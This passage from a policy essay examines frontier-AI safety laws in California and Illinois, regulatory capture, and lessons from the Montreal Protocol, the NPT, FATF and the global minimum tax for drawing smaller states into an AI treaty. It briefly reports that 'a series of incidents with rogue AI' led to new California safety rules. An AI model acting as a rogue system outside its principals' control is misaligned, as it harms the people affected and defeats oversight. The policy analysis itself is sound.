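The start-ups were worried about losing the free models they built on. Under the bill, a developer had to take reasonable care that its model would not cause catastrophic harm, even after someone else had modified it, unless the modifier had spent more than $10 million on the changes. A company like Meta could respond by no longer publishing its weights. The legislature narrowed the bill in August 2024, and Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. According to Xinhua's *California enacts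 new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that it applied strict standards based on a model's size without properly considering whether anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting.

Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the law requires major AI companies to disclose how they plan to reduce catastrophic risks, creates a way to report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. It also starts work on CalCompute, a public computing cluster that could help researchers and small developers. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weaker provisions on safety and liability to lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), an OpenAI spokesperson called it "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government" if the state implemented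 it correctly.

| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Those whose models exceed 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training cost | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish and follow a safety framework | Publish and follow a safety framework |
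| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | Yes, from 2028 |

Illinois restored the audit requirement in July 2026. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York had dropped a similar requirement during negotiations heavily influenced by industry, and that technology lobbyists strongly opposed the Illinois bill, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not. Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI* reports that both companies publicly supported it, while trade groups warned about liability and, despite the revenue limit, the effect on open-source work.

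In September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws. SB 813 creates a voluntary system in which independent organisations assess AI models (Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars anyone not on it from doing certain audits. OpenAI supported both laws and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, opposed both because California would have its own standards while national and international ones were still developing.

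Later that month, after a series of incidents with rogue AI, Newsom ordered state agencies to write new safety rules that revive parts of SB 1047, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Developers that accept a mild law may therefore face stricter rules later.

### Whether safety rules protect the leading companies

Regulatory capture occurs when a rule or a regulator ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. In AI, the argument is that safety rules have high fixed costs, which frontier developers can easily pay but smaller rivals can't. Some of those rivals would then leave the market, and the frontier developers may gain more from the reduced competition than they spend on compliance.

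The Illinois law places its heaviest duties on companies with revenue above $500 million, so it raises their costs and barely affects those of smaller rivals. This is evidence against the view that Anthropic and OpenAI want to hurt start-ups when they support laws that regulate them, since a company with that aim would have asked for a lower threshold or none.

The lobbying record also better fits a different kind of capture, in which industry pressure weakens the law for everyone, including the largest developers, as it did in California and New York. OpenAI opposed the strict bill in 2024 and now supports audits while asking for one national law. It may now see the danger differently, or it may prefer one predictable law to a series of state laws, and neither explanation requires a plan to eliminate small competitors. The columnist in The Indian Express adds that the case for regulation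 doesn't depend on what chief executives want, since a few companies' internal policies shouldn't govern such a powerful technology.

Size exemptions remove the direct costs, but a small company can still be burdened indirectly, for example through its supplier. A frontier developer that promises in its safety framework to keep dangerous biological knowledge from unknown users may require its customers to identify their own users and keep records. A biotechnology start-up with five employees would then have to comply or lose access to the model. A treaty could limit this by requiring developers to treat customers equally and to justify such conditions.

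A small firm could also arguably become a frontier developer under SB 53 by adapting a model above 10^26 FLOP, because the law counts compute from the original training run as well as from any later changes. Without $500 million in revenue, the firm would have only the lighter duties. The EU's one-third rule is much clearer for such a firm.

A growing company may also cross a threshold, and the effect depends on whether the law counts revenue or compute. Suppose full compliance costs $5 million a year. A company that reaches $500 million in revenue would spend one per cent of it on compliance, which gives it little reason to stop growing. A young company with $10 million in revenue could raise enough from investors to train a model above the European compute threshold, and would then spend half its revenue on compliance. A national champion can easily be in that position, so the capture argument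 is strongest for companies like Mistral and weakest for ordinary start-ups. Applying the rules only to companies with both high compute and high revenue would protect these low-revenue companies, but it would also exempt a poorly funded laboratory with a dangerous model.

The leading developers could gain more from influencing the tests than from influencing the thresholds. Mangalwedhe warned India not to "outsource the test suite to the three firms being tested". The companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If a treaty later copied those standards, latecomers would have to adapt to procedures that the leaders had designed around their own products. Auditors may also be scarce.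 ACT says the EU has too few approved bodies for the coming assessments, and if there is a queue, a large customer is likely to get better service than a start-up.

### When a common standard is worth paying for

A company that sells abroad can gain from an international rule even if the rule is strict. Suppose, for illustration, that ten countries each require a different safety test that costs €50,000. An exporter to all ten pays €500,000. If the countries agree on one tougher test that costs €120,000 and accept each other's results, the exporter saves €380,000, but a firm that sells only at home pays €70,000 more. Companies in the same country could therefore disagree about a treaty.

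The Commission has some evidence that missing standards raise companies' costs. It asked companies in its voluntary AI Pact what they would pay if the EU's high-risk rules applied before common technical standards were ready. It estimated that costs would rise by 34 per cent on average, or between €68 million and €204 million a year across the EU. Judging by the published percentages, only 15 or 30 companies answered, and two-fifths of them gave no figure, so the estimate is very rough.

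A larger consultation in 2025 drew 230 responses, 90 of them from companies. About as many companies complained of uncertainty about future laws (27) as of the work of adapting their procedures (25). A stable treaty could reduce that uncertainty, but one whose thresholds changed at short notice would increase it.

American lawyers disagree about whether similar laws in several states amount to one standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says California, New York and Illinois have effectively created a national standard, because developers will operate in all three states. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says the Illinois law adds to a patchwork of state laws. Both descriptions are fair, because the main duties are alike but a company that complies with California's law still has to buy an audit for Illinois.

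Independent tests can also help an unknown company sell its products. A hospital that considers software from a new Kenyan firm can't easily judge its safety, so it may buy from Microsoft because it knows the name. A certificate that the hospital trusts would let the Kenyan firm compete on quality and price. Companies already pay for certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard for managing AI, partly to reassure customers. The Commission promises signatories of its code more trust as well as less paperwork, which may be why companies as small as Pleias signed. The benefit depends on the price of the test, because the Kenyan firm couldn't afford one that costs as much as it earns in a year.

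Support for common standards doesn't always extend to binding ones. The *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), which the Africa ICT Alliance published, asks governments to avoid "policy fragmentation" and support cooperation across borders. But it calls for flexible rules and "market-driven standards", and doesn't ask for any binding safety rule or for tests of powerful models. Its other requests are for electricity, data centres, computing power, data and skills. The governments in the Group of 77 asked for similar help at the same meeting.

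The Business Software Alliance opposed even California's voluntary framework, saying it wanted to avoid fragmented regulation. A company that wants one binding rule should be willing to support a specific text, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in Illinois. Non-frontier developers don't appear to have done this for any international safety standard, though nobody has yet offered them one that would burden them.

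### How companies can affect a treaty

Companies have the most influence through their governments, especially in a country with a single national champion in AI. A French minister negotiating training limits can hardly ignore Mistral. The thousands of small firms that only use AI are harder to organise, even if together they employ far more people. A government may therefore overstate what its economy would lose from a limit on training and pay too little attention to the risk that local firms will lose access to foreign models.

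Large companies can also influence the rules less visibly, through technical standards bodies. A treaty might require only that developers test for dangerous capabilities, and leave a committee of engineers to decide what counts as a test. Large companies can pay employees to attend committee meetings for years, while a start-up with ten engineers can hardly spare one. Public money for small firms' travel and expert advice would reduce this imbalance fairly cheaply.

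Companies can also relocate or withdraw from a market. A company can't avoid rules such as the AI Act by moving its laboratory, because they apply to anyone who sells in the EU, but it might avoid a treaty rule tied to the location of data centres by moving a training run to a country outside the treaty. Withdrawing from a market is easier for a global company than for a local one. In 2024 Meta kept some of its new models out of the EU, a market of about 450 million people, because it considered the rules unpredictable. Kenya has far less bargaining power. If it alone demanded safety tests in Swahili, a foreign developer might stop serving Kenyan customers, and the local start-ups that relied on its model would suffer first. If fifty countries demanded tests in their main languages under one agreement, leaving Kenya would save the developer little.

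## Why weaker states accepted or refused earlier binding rules

Weaker states have had to decide before whether to accept binding international rules, on ozone-depleting chemicals, nuclear weapons, money laundering and corporate tax. In each case, stronger states wrote most of the rules, some governments held out, and enough time has passed to see whether those that joined complied. All four regimes survived, so they can't show how often such attempts fail.

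### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required its parties to cut their production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (used in refrigerators and to make foam) and similar chemicals. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per person each year could delay its cuts by ten years.

China and India refused to join on those terms. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, explains that rich countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but used 88 per cent of the CFCs. Both governments thought those countries should pay the extra cost of replacing CFCs. India also feared depending on substitutes that only foreign companies could make. Two-thirds of India's CFC users were small or informal businesses, and the government didn't know how to find them, let alone switch them to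 substitutes.

China and India's refusal mattered because the two countries could cancel out everyone else's cuts in CFCs. Pfluger notes that even if China, India, Indonesia and Brazil had kept to the Protocol's schedule, the projected growth in their use would have doubled the 1986 level of CFC production. R, the harm a state avoids through its own membership, was therefore well above zero for China and India.

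The grace period did satisfy some governments. The scale of contributions in the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) lists 23 developing countries, including Brazil, Kenya and Mexico, that had already joined and would owe nothing. Some of them may have joined because they expected to receive money later.

The money came at that meeting, in London in June 1990, where the parties agreed on a much larger bargain:

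- A Multilateral Fund would have $160 million for three years, and up to $80 million more as other countries joined. It would pay "all agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of switching to substitutes after subtracting any savings.
- Developing and rich countries would each hold seven of the 14 seats on the Fund's executive committee. If consensus failed, a decision would need a two-thirds majority that included most members of each group.
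- All parties would take "every practicable step" to transfer substitutes and related technology on fair terms.
- A developing country that couldn't comply because the money or technology hadn't arrived could notify the other parties. They could not start non-compliance proceedings against it before they had met to consider the case.
- Parties would restrict trade with countries outside the Protocol. They had to ban imports of CFCs from them from 1990 and exports to them from 1993, and would later ban imports of some products containing CFCs.

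Britain promised at least $9 million, or $15 million if other major consumers still holding out joined. The hardest talks were about technology. The Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990) describes several days of sometimes heated negotiation before India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, said she would urge her government to join. India had wanted guaranteed technology transfers, and a commitment to take "every practicable step" is weaker than a guarantee.

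The official record shows only that the Chinese and Indian delegates promised to recommend the amended text at home, although Pfluger writes that both countries signed in June 1990. China joined the London Amendment on 14 June 1991, according to ECOLEX's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. India acceded to the Protocol on 19 June 1992, according to a United Nations notice (1992). The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* counts 17 countries that acceded in the year after the London meeting.

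It is unclear how much of this was due to the money. Pfluger considers payments the dominant factor but thinks the threat of trade sanctions also moved India, which joined six months before the ban on exports to non-members began. Domestic politics helped in China, where the environment agency stood to gain staff and authority by running the Fund's projects, whereas India's environment ministry expected only a costly and unpopular job.

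India had also expected about $2 billion from the Fund but had received just over $10 million, according to Sharma (1995) in *The phase continues*. The expectation was never realistic, because $2 billion was more than eight times the most the whole Fund could have had in its first three years. Down To Earth's *The road ahead* later put India's share at about $40 million of the $570 million the Fund had allocated, second only to China's.

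Compliance has still been very good. In November 2026 the Ozone Secretariat said countries had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. Air measurements have helped to expose cheating. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. The parties are now trying to explain why the atmosphere contains more HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, than countries' reports imply.

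Donors have kept paying for as long as the duties have applied. The Multilateral Fund's published three-year budgets total about $6.2 billion for 1991 to 2026. For 2027 to 2029, the parties agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new money. allAfrica's *Rwanda* gives the official estimate of need as $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, so the agreed budget covers 41 to 57 per cent of that. A poorer country that joins for the money has to trust that donors will keep renewing the funding.

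### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which entered into force in 1970, openly divides its parties into two classes. The five states that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1 January 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China) may keep their weapons. All other parties promise never to acquire any and accept IAEA inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promises the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

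About 190 states have accepted this unequal bargain, many of them because of their neighbours. Argentina and Brazil each had a nuclear programme that worried the other. They set up a joint inspection agency in 1991 and then joined the NPT, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. A state in that position gains from its own membership, because a reassured neighbour has less reason to build a bomb. Others joined under pressure from an ally, as South Korea did in 1975, and many did not want nuclear weapons.

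Promising states access to peaceful nuclear technology has had mixed results. Wiaterek and colleagues praise the IAEA for building safety standards into its training and infrastructure programmes. They also mention the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost more than $2 billion and never operated. Countries gain little from a right to a technology if they lack the engineers and institutions to run it.

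India refused to join the NPT because it considered the treaty discriminatory. It tested a nuclear device in 1974, and the main suppliers of nuclear equipment responded by forming a group to restrict exports. For decades India had little access to foreign fuel and reactors. In 2008, after India agreed to put some of its reactors under IAEA inspection, the suppliers exempted it from their main restriction at the urging of the United States. India kept its weapons and stayed outside the NPT. Members that had given up the nuclear option in return for access could reasonably question what they had gained by doing so.

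The non-nuclear states also gave up a source of bargaining power in 1995, when the parties extended the NPT's original 25-year term indefinitely. They got a stronger review process and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons, but they could no longer make renewal conditional on faster disarmament.

Some states that had accepted inspections under the NPT later refused wider ones. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was checking its declared sites. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and lets them visit more places at short notice. More than 130 states have brought it into force, but each state must agree to it separately, even if it accepted the original inspections. Brazil has long refused, saying the nuclear powers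 should first make progress on disarmament, and it also wants to protect its enrichment technology. Egypt objects to accepting more duties while Israel remains outside the NPT.

Iraq, Libya and North Korea all secretly pursued nuclear weapons while they were members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Even so, the weapons have spread less than President Kennedy feared. He warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s, and nine have them today. The treaty is probably part of the reason, but American security guarantees and the cost of a weapons programme also held states back.

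### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) spread its rules without a treaty or a fund. The G7 countries set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its recommendations, which require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments, are not legally binding. It has 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, most through regional bodies.

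FATF made its standards hard to refuse by listing "non-cooperative" countries and territories. In June 2000, it named 15, including Nauru, Panama and the Philippines. None of the 15 was then a member. It named eight more the following year, and by late 2006 it had removed all 23 after they changed their laws or practices.

FATF now publishes a "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring and a shorter list of countries against which it recommends special measures. Listing hurts mainly because foreign banks become more cautious, which makes payments slower and loans more expensive. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that being on the grey list cut a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. The effect is uncertain because many listed countries have other problems that put investors off. Pakistan was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022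 and completed 34 required actions to get off it.

In this case almost all the pressure comes from E, the cost of exclusion. A government passes the laws because its importers and banks need foreign payments, whether or not it agrees with the rules or has signed anything.

A state that adopts such rules may not enforce them. FATF's own review in 2022 found that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations under its recommendations, up from 36 per cent in 2012. Countries did much worse on what those laws achieved. About half had adequate rules for finding out who really owns a company, but only 9 per cent applied them effectively.

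One experiment suggests that the pressure changed behaviour as well as laws, at least in some places. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of requests for hard-to-trace companies to incorporation firms in more than 180 countries. Firms in tax havens were more likely to ask for proper identification than firms in rich countries, and American firms did particularly badly. The havens had faced years of threats, while the countries that led FATF had put much less pressure on themselves. The United States later passed a law requiring companies to report their owners, but in 2025 its Treasury exempted American companies.

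### The global minimum tax

On 8 October 2021, 136 of the 140 countries and territories in an OECD-led group agreed on a two-pillar tax deal. Pillar One would let countries tax some of the profits that the largest multinationals earn from local customers, even if the companies have no local office. The Financial Express' *Deal reached on global minimum corporate tax* (2021) puts the profits involved at more than $125 billion. Pillar Two is a minimum tax of 15 per cent on companies with revenue above €750 million, according to Baker McKenzie's *Africa* (2021), and the OECD expected it to raise about $150 billion a year.

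Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka declined. Ezenagu (2021) points out that Nigeria and Kenya have the largest economies in West and East Africa. The countries that declined were therefore not those with the least bargaining power. Pakistan had accepted an earlier version in July and then withdrew, according to Tax Journal's *The two-pillar framework*.

Kenya objected that it would have to stop levying its new digital services tax, and it also disliked the dispute settlement mechanism. Reuters' *Kenya spurns global tax deal saying numbers need interrogation* quotes a Kenyan tax official, Terra Saidimu, who said a country should know what it will get before it gives up what it has. Nigeria also feared losing revenue. Bloomberg's *Nigeria shunned OECD-backed tax agreement over revenue concerns* (2022) reports that Nigeria introduced its own digital services tax in January 2022. Africa Confidential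 reports that finance ministers from other developing countries complained of a choice between two bad options that they had no part in negotiating.

The states that refused lost little at first. The Kenya Revenue Authority's *What is the Inclusive Framework?* explains that Kenya remained a full member of the OECD-led group and kept taking part in its work.

But under Pillar Two, any country that keeps taxes low gives up revenue that other countries can collect. Suppose a multinational earns $100 million in a country that taxes profits at 5 per cent. It pays $5 million there, and its home country can collect another $10 million to bring the total up to 15 per cent. If the low-tax country raises its own rate for such companies to 15 per cent, the multinational still pays $15 million, but all of it goes to that country, which therefore gains nothing by keeping the lower rate.

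Both African holdouts have since adopted the deal's minimum tax at home, which brought in money, without accepting the dispute mechanism they disliked. Kenya passed a 15 per cent minimum tax for large multinationals in December 2024 and replaced its digital services tax with another tax on foreign digital companies. Nigeria's minimum tax took effect in January 2026.

Saidimu's caution about Pillar One looks justified. Negotiators missed their June 2024 deadline for a treaty to put it into effect, so countries that had promised to give up their digital taxes still had no new share of profits to replace them.

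The United States then obtained an exception to Pillar Two. President Trump declared in January 2025 that the deal had no force in the United States, and Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied it to American companies. In June the G7 agreed to exempt multinationals with American parent companies from the top-up taxes that other countries collect on profits earned elsewhere. The wider group accepted the exemption in January 2026.

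Under the exemption, Kenya can still charge American companies its own minimum tax on what they earn in Kenya, but there is less pressure on low-tax countries. If the multinational in the example is American, other foreign governments can no longer collect the missing $10 million, although the United States may collect some of it under its own minimum tax. French and Japanese companies remain subject to the full rules and have a fair complaint.

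Many developing countries have tried to move international tax rules to a forum where they have more votes. In November 2023, African states won a UN committee vote, 125 to 48, to begin work on a tax convention, despite opposition from most rich countries. The United States walked out of the talks in February 2025.

### How the levers compare

| Lever | Montreal Protocol | NPT | FATF | Minimum tax |
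|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Fund for the extra costs of compliance | Voluntary aid | Some training | New tax revenue |
| Access | Substitutes and technology | Peaceful nuclear technology | Normal banking relations | Little |
| Delay | Ten years | None for the main promise | Deadlines in action plans | Flexible start at home |
| Exclusion | Trade bans | Limits on nuclear exports | Public lists | Other countries collect the tax |
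| Voice | Half the seats on the Fund's committee | No say over who may keep weapons | Membership for a minority | A seat, but complaints of little influence |

Exclusion worked fastest and cost its users least, but it works only when members control something the holdout wants. When the London meeting opened, the Protocol's parties accounted for over 90 per cent of the production and use of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to the Ozone Secretariat. A trade ban by countries with a tenth of the market would have achieved little. The FATF case also shows that a government threatened with exclusion may do just enough to get off a list.

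Payment mattered most when other countries needed a holdout to make an expensive change. China and India could demand a fund because their factories could produce enough ozone-depleting chemicals to undermine the Montreal Protocol. Nauru had no similar leverage over FATF and wasn't offered similar help. A poor state's importance to the problem seems to have affected its treatment more than its poverty did.

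The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, which satisfied many governments but not China and India, the two whose absence would have done the most damage. Offering access to technology or materials can stop working as an incentive to join if holdouts eventually get it too, as India did with nuclear fuel while remaining outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Voice alone did not persuade a holdout to join in any of these cases, but its absence did lasting damage, including Brazil's resistance to new inspections and the rival tax talks at the UN. The Montreal Protocol used all five levers and has the best record of compliance, but it also had the easiest problem to solve, so the levers can't fully explain its success.

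Rich countries didn't intend to repeat the bargain. At the London meeting, an unnamed major contributor said the Fund shouldn't set a precedent for other negotiations. The amended Protocol contains a similar reservation about other environmental issues.

### Where the comparisons with AI fail

Ozone-depleting chemicals had substitutes that still kept refrigerators cold, and some CFC makers could sell them. A laboratory barred from training a model above a compute limit has no equally capable model to build instead. This also makes compensation difficult. The Fund could calculate the cost of converting a foam factory, but nobody can reliably price a model India never trained. The ozone comparison fits registers and inspectors better, because a fund could calculate their costs.

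Companies also hope to use AI in almost every industry, whereas CFCs mattered to only a handful. The Multilateral Fund's budgets over 36 years total less than 2 per cent of private investment in AI in 2025. Scientists can detect a banned chemical in the air, but a secret training run leaves no similar trace.

Nuclear inspectors also have an easier job than AI inspectors would. They can weigh plutonium and seal its container, and the IAEA treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors could count AI chips too, but the same chips can run a hospital's software or train a dangerous model. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb hardly changes, while better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given capability. Fear of the neighbours, which brought Argentina and Brazil into the NPT, is also largely missing for AI, since a country like Kenya has little reason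 to worry that Tanzania will train a frontier model.

FATF can tolerate a lot of poor enforcement because even patchy controls make money laundering harder and more expensive. However, a single gap in a register of data centres could hide a training run. An AI version of FATF's list would also need backing from the governments that control the supply of chips. The most important of these, the United States, opposes global AI rules, and China is building an alternative supply.

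The minimum tax survived without full American participation because other countries could still tax American companies on their own territory. Excusing American developers from a safety treaty would weaken it much more. Kenya or Norway could test American models sold there, but neither could supervise training in Texas or stop an American laboratory from using a dangerous model internally. Smaller states that joined would bear compliance costs and give up policy choices while much of the danger remained.

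## Terms that could bring smaller states into an AI agreement

Some smaller states matter much more than others to an agreement on frontier AI. If Malaysia stayed out, it could host a training run that the members had banned, while Moldova's absence would have little practical effect. Negotiators should base their offer to a holdout on how much damage it could do from outside the agreement.

### How a holdout could weaken the agreement

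The most obvious danger is that developers move training to a country outside the agreement. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) warns of "regulatory havens", where developers might relocate because safety standards are weak. A haven needs chips, electricity and a government that doesn't scrutinise the training. The 30,000 chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 50 megawatts, so countries that already have large data centres, such as India, Malaysia, Norway and the United Arab Emirates, matter most. A country without large data centres could still become a haven fairly quickly, since Finke puts the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre at 12 months. Malawi, with few chips and an unreliable electricity supply, is a very unlikely choice.

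Chips for a banned project could also pass through a state that has not joined. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips, partly because so few companies make them, rather than relying on finding secret data centres. The agreement would therefore need the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, which control parts of the supply, and trading hubs such as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not most of Africa and the Pacific. The same report notes that concentrating AI computing in fewer places, for instance through export controls, reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial. This makes verification easier, but it also means the major powers could make a smaller state's consent unnecessary by keeping chips out of the country.

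A laboratory in a country outside the agreement could publish the weights of a model that members would have banned, and people everywhere could download it. This risk comes mainly from the few countries with capable laboratories, such as France, India and South Korea, and hardly at all from well over a hundred others. Almost any country could host the files, since a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter fits on an ordinary one-terabyte disk. Adding more members wouldn't solve the hosting problem, because such a disk is just as hard to find in a member state.

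An agreement's legitimacy depends partly on how many states join. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) says that a club of like-minded countries could start sooner and share sensitive information more easily, but that other states would see its standards as less legitimate and comply with them less. The South Centre goes further and says that discussions of AI governance are legitimate only if developing countries have an equal voice. Malawi's absence alone would matter little, but if most of Africa stayed out, a state that hosted banned training could more easily present itself as resisting a rich countries' club. This is a real drawback of a small club, but such a club can still spread its rules far beyond its own members, as the Financial Action Task Force did.

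An agreement would also need more states over time. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in the United States estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If China paused too, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. At that stage, only a handful of other countries could undo the agreement. But if algorithms improve threefold each year, a run that takes 30,000 chips today would take 3,000 in about two years and 300 in a little over four, so many more countries could host it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) expects that, in the long run, developers could build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware, and questions whether states would accept the monitoring needed to prevent it.

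A single strong holdout might end the agreement. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention lets a state withdraw from a treaty, under strict conditions, after an unforeseen and fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks a likely trigger would be an outsider with a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members.

### Certification backed by trade

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would work in four steps:

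1. The organisation sets minimum standards and checks whether each country has put them into law and can enforce them.
2. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.
3. They may also stop exporting AI chips and models to uncertified countries.
4. The organisation can make these trade bans a condition of certification, so that every member has to enforce them.

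In one version, a country would have to license developers of models above 10^24 FLOP, companies that use a lot of compute for training, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

The main offer is continued trade, but the proposal also addresses compliance costs. A country without its own regulator could ask the organisation to inspect companies on its behalf and would only have to impose the penalties itself. Civil aviation provides a precedent for such help. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, the International Civil Aviation Organization sent its own staff, and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States came to train Kyrgyz officials.

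The import ban would put very uneven pressure on smaller states. India, which sells software to the world, would feel it much more than Malawi, which sells tobacco and tea and uses AI trained elsewhere. Customs officers would also struggle to tell which AI had helped to design a product, and Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. Chips are easier to control, and Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement under which a country without a certified regime could not import advanced chips.

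Making enforcement a condition of membership would help smaller states because no large power could choose whom to punish. But Trager and colleagues warn that if a key country left, others might follow, and the agreement might not survive. The proposal would also treat countries differently in practice. Those with leading developers would inspect their own companies, partly to stop trade secrets from leaking through international inspectors, while countries that can't afford a regulator would have to admit outside inspectors. This is a sensible way to protect dangerous knowledge, but it resembles the division between two classes of member that critics object to in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

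### What the MIRI draft offers

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. They suggest offering other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that stayed out could face sanctions and visa bans if controls on chips weren't enough. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could take further steps to disrupt the project.

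Scher and colleagues expect other countries to join once they understand the risks better. This is the weakest part of their case, because understanding the danger better wouldn't make Malawi's membership any more useful in averting it.

The draft would also affect ordinary users of computing by banning any collection of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a Kenyan university with a modest cluster might have to move it or let monitors in. A low limit makes evasion harder, but it imposes obligations on many more countries.

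The plan could proceed in stages, with transparency and confidence-building measures before any halt, so a smaller state could accept an early stage without giving up much. It would still be joining a process that the United States and China control, and it would want to know whether it had to accept the later stages too.

### Joint laboratories and middle-power coalitions

Governments could offer smaller states a share in what an international laboratory produces, instead of offering access in exchange for restraint. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a joint project that would check the safety of its systems before releasing them and divide the economic gains among members. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests that members of a joint safety project could jointly own commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply.

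A share of the laboratory's profits would count towards what a state receives for joining (T), but nobody knows how large that share would be, and the laboratory would first need to produce something useful. The MAGIC proposal also lists greater global safety as a reason to join, even for countries without access to the internal research. That argument fails for most smaller states because they would be just as safe if they stayed out.

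A coalition of middle powers could start without waiting for the United States or China. Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have all signed the Call for Control, which gives such a coalition a political basis. It could offer other countries pooled evaluators and a full role in drafting the rules. Its leverage would come from access to its markets, including the EU's, and perhaps from control over chipmaking machines. Trager and colleagues think a smaller group could also make a wider agreement easier, because the remaining countries would know the group could go ahead without them.

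Such a coalition would be much better at enforcing duties on deployment than limits on training, because the largest training runs would take place outside its territory. The Dutch government would also risk American retaliation if it used ASML's machines as leverage against American companies.

The leading AI states might also need concessions to join an agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats joining a treaty as a choice between cooperating and racing. A country that expects to win the race, values winning highly and sees little danger of catastrophe will stay out. But under plausible assumptions, even a country with an 80 per cent chance of winning might join, and a country that is behind could offer concessions to persuade it. Most smaller states have little to offer Washington. The EU or South Korea could offer better market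 access or a secure supply of parts, but this would persuade the American government only if it came to see AI as much more dangerous than it does now.

### Different duties for different countries

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) is closer to what developing countries have asked for. Duties would vary with a country's level of development, technological capacity and existing institutions. Leading developers would be responsible for assessing and controlling the risks of frontier models, while the people and countries affected would have a right to supervise them. The framework also recommends sharing technology and helping poorer countries build computing centres.

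This proposal relies on pressure much less than the MIRI draft does. An international body would continually assess how well countries took part and kept their commitments, and a poor assessment would damage a country's reputation. That might worry Singapore, but it probably wouldn't stop a government that could attract a billion-dollar data centre by ignoring the rules.

According to the framework, a regulatory gap in one country could endanger everyone. Lighter duties for poorer countries could create such a gap unless every country still has to register large data centres from the start.

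Sorting countries by level of development could give China lighter duties, because it negotiates with the developing countries even though it has frontier developers. The climate convention used fixed lists of countries, and China kept the lighter duties of a developing country long after its emissions had become the largest in the world. An AI treaty would do better to tie the heaviest duties to training runs and chips. Those duties would then apply to China from the start and to India as its industry grew.

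### Shared computing and voluntary funds

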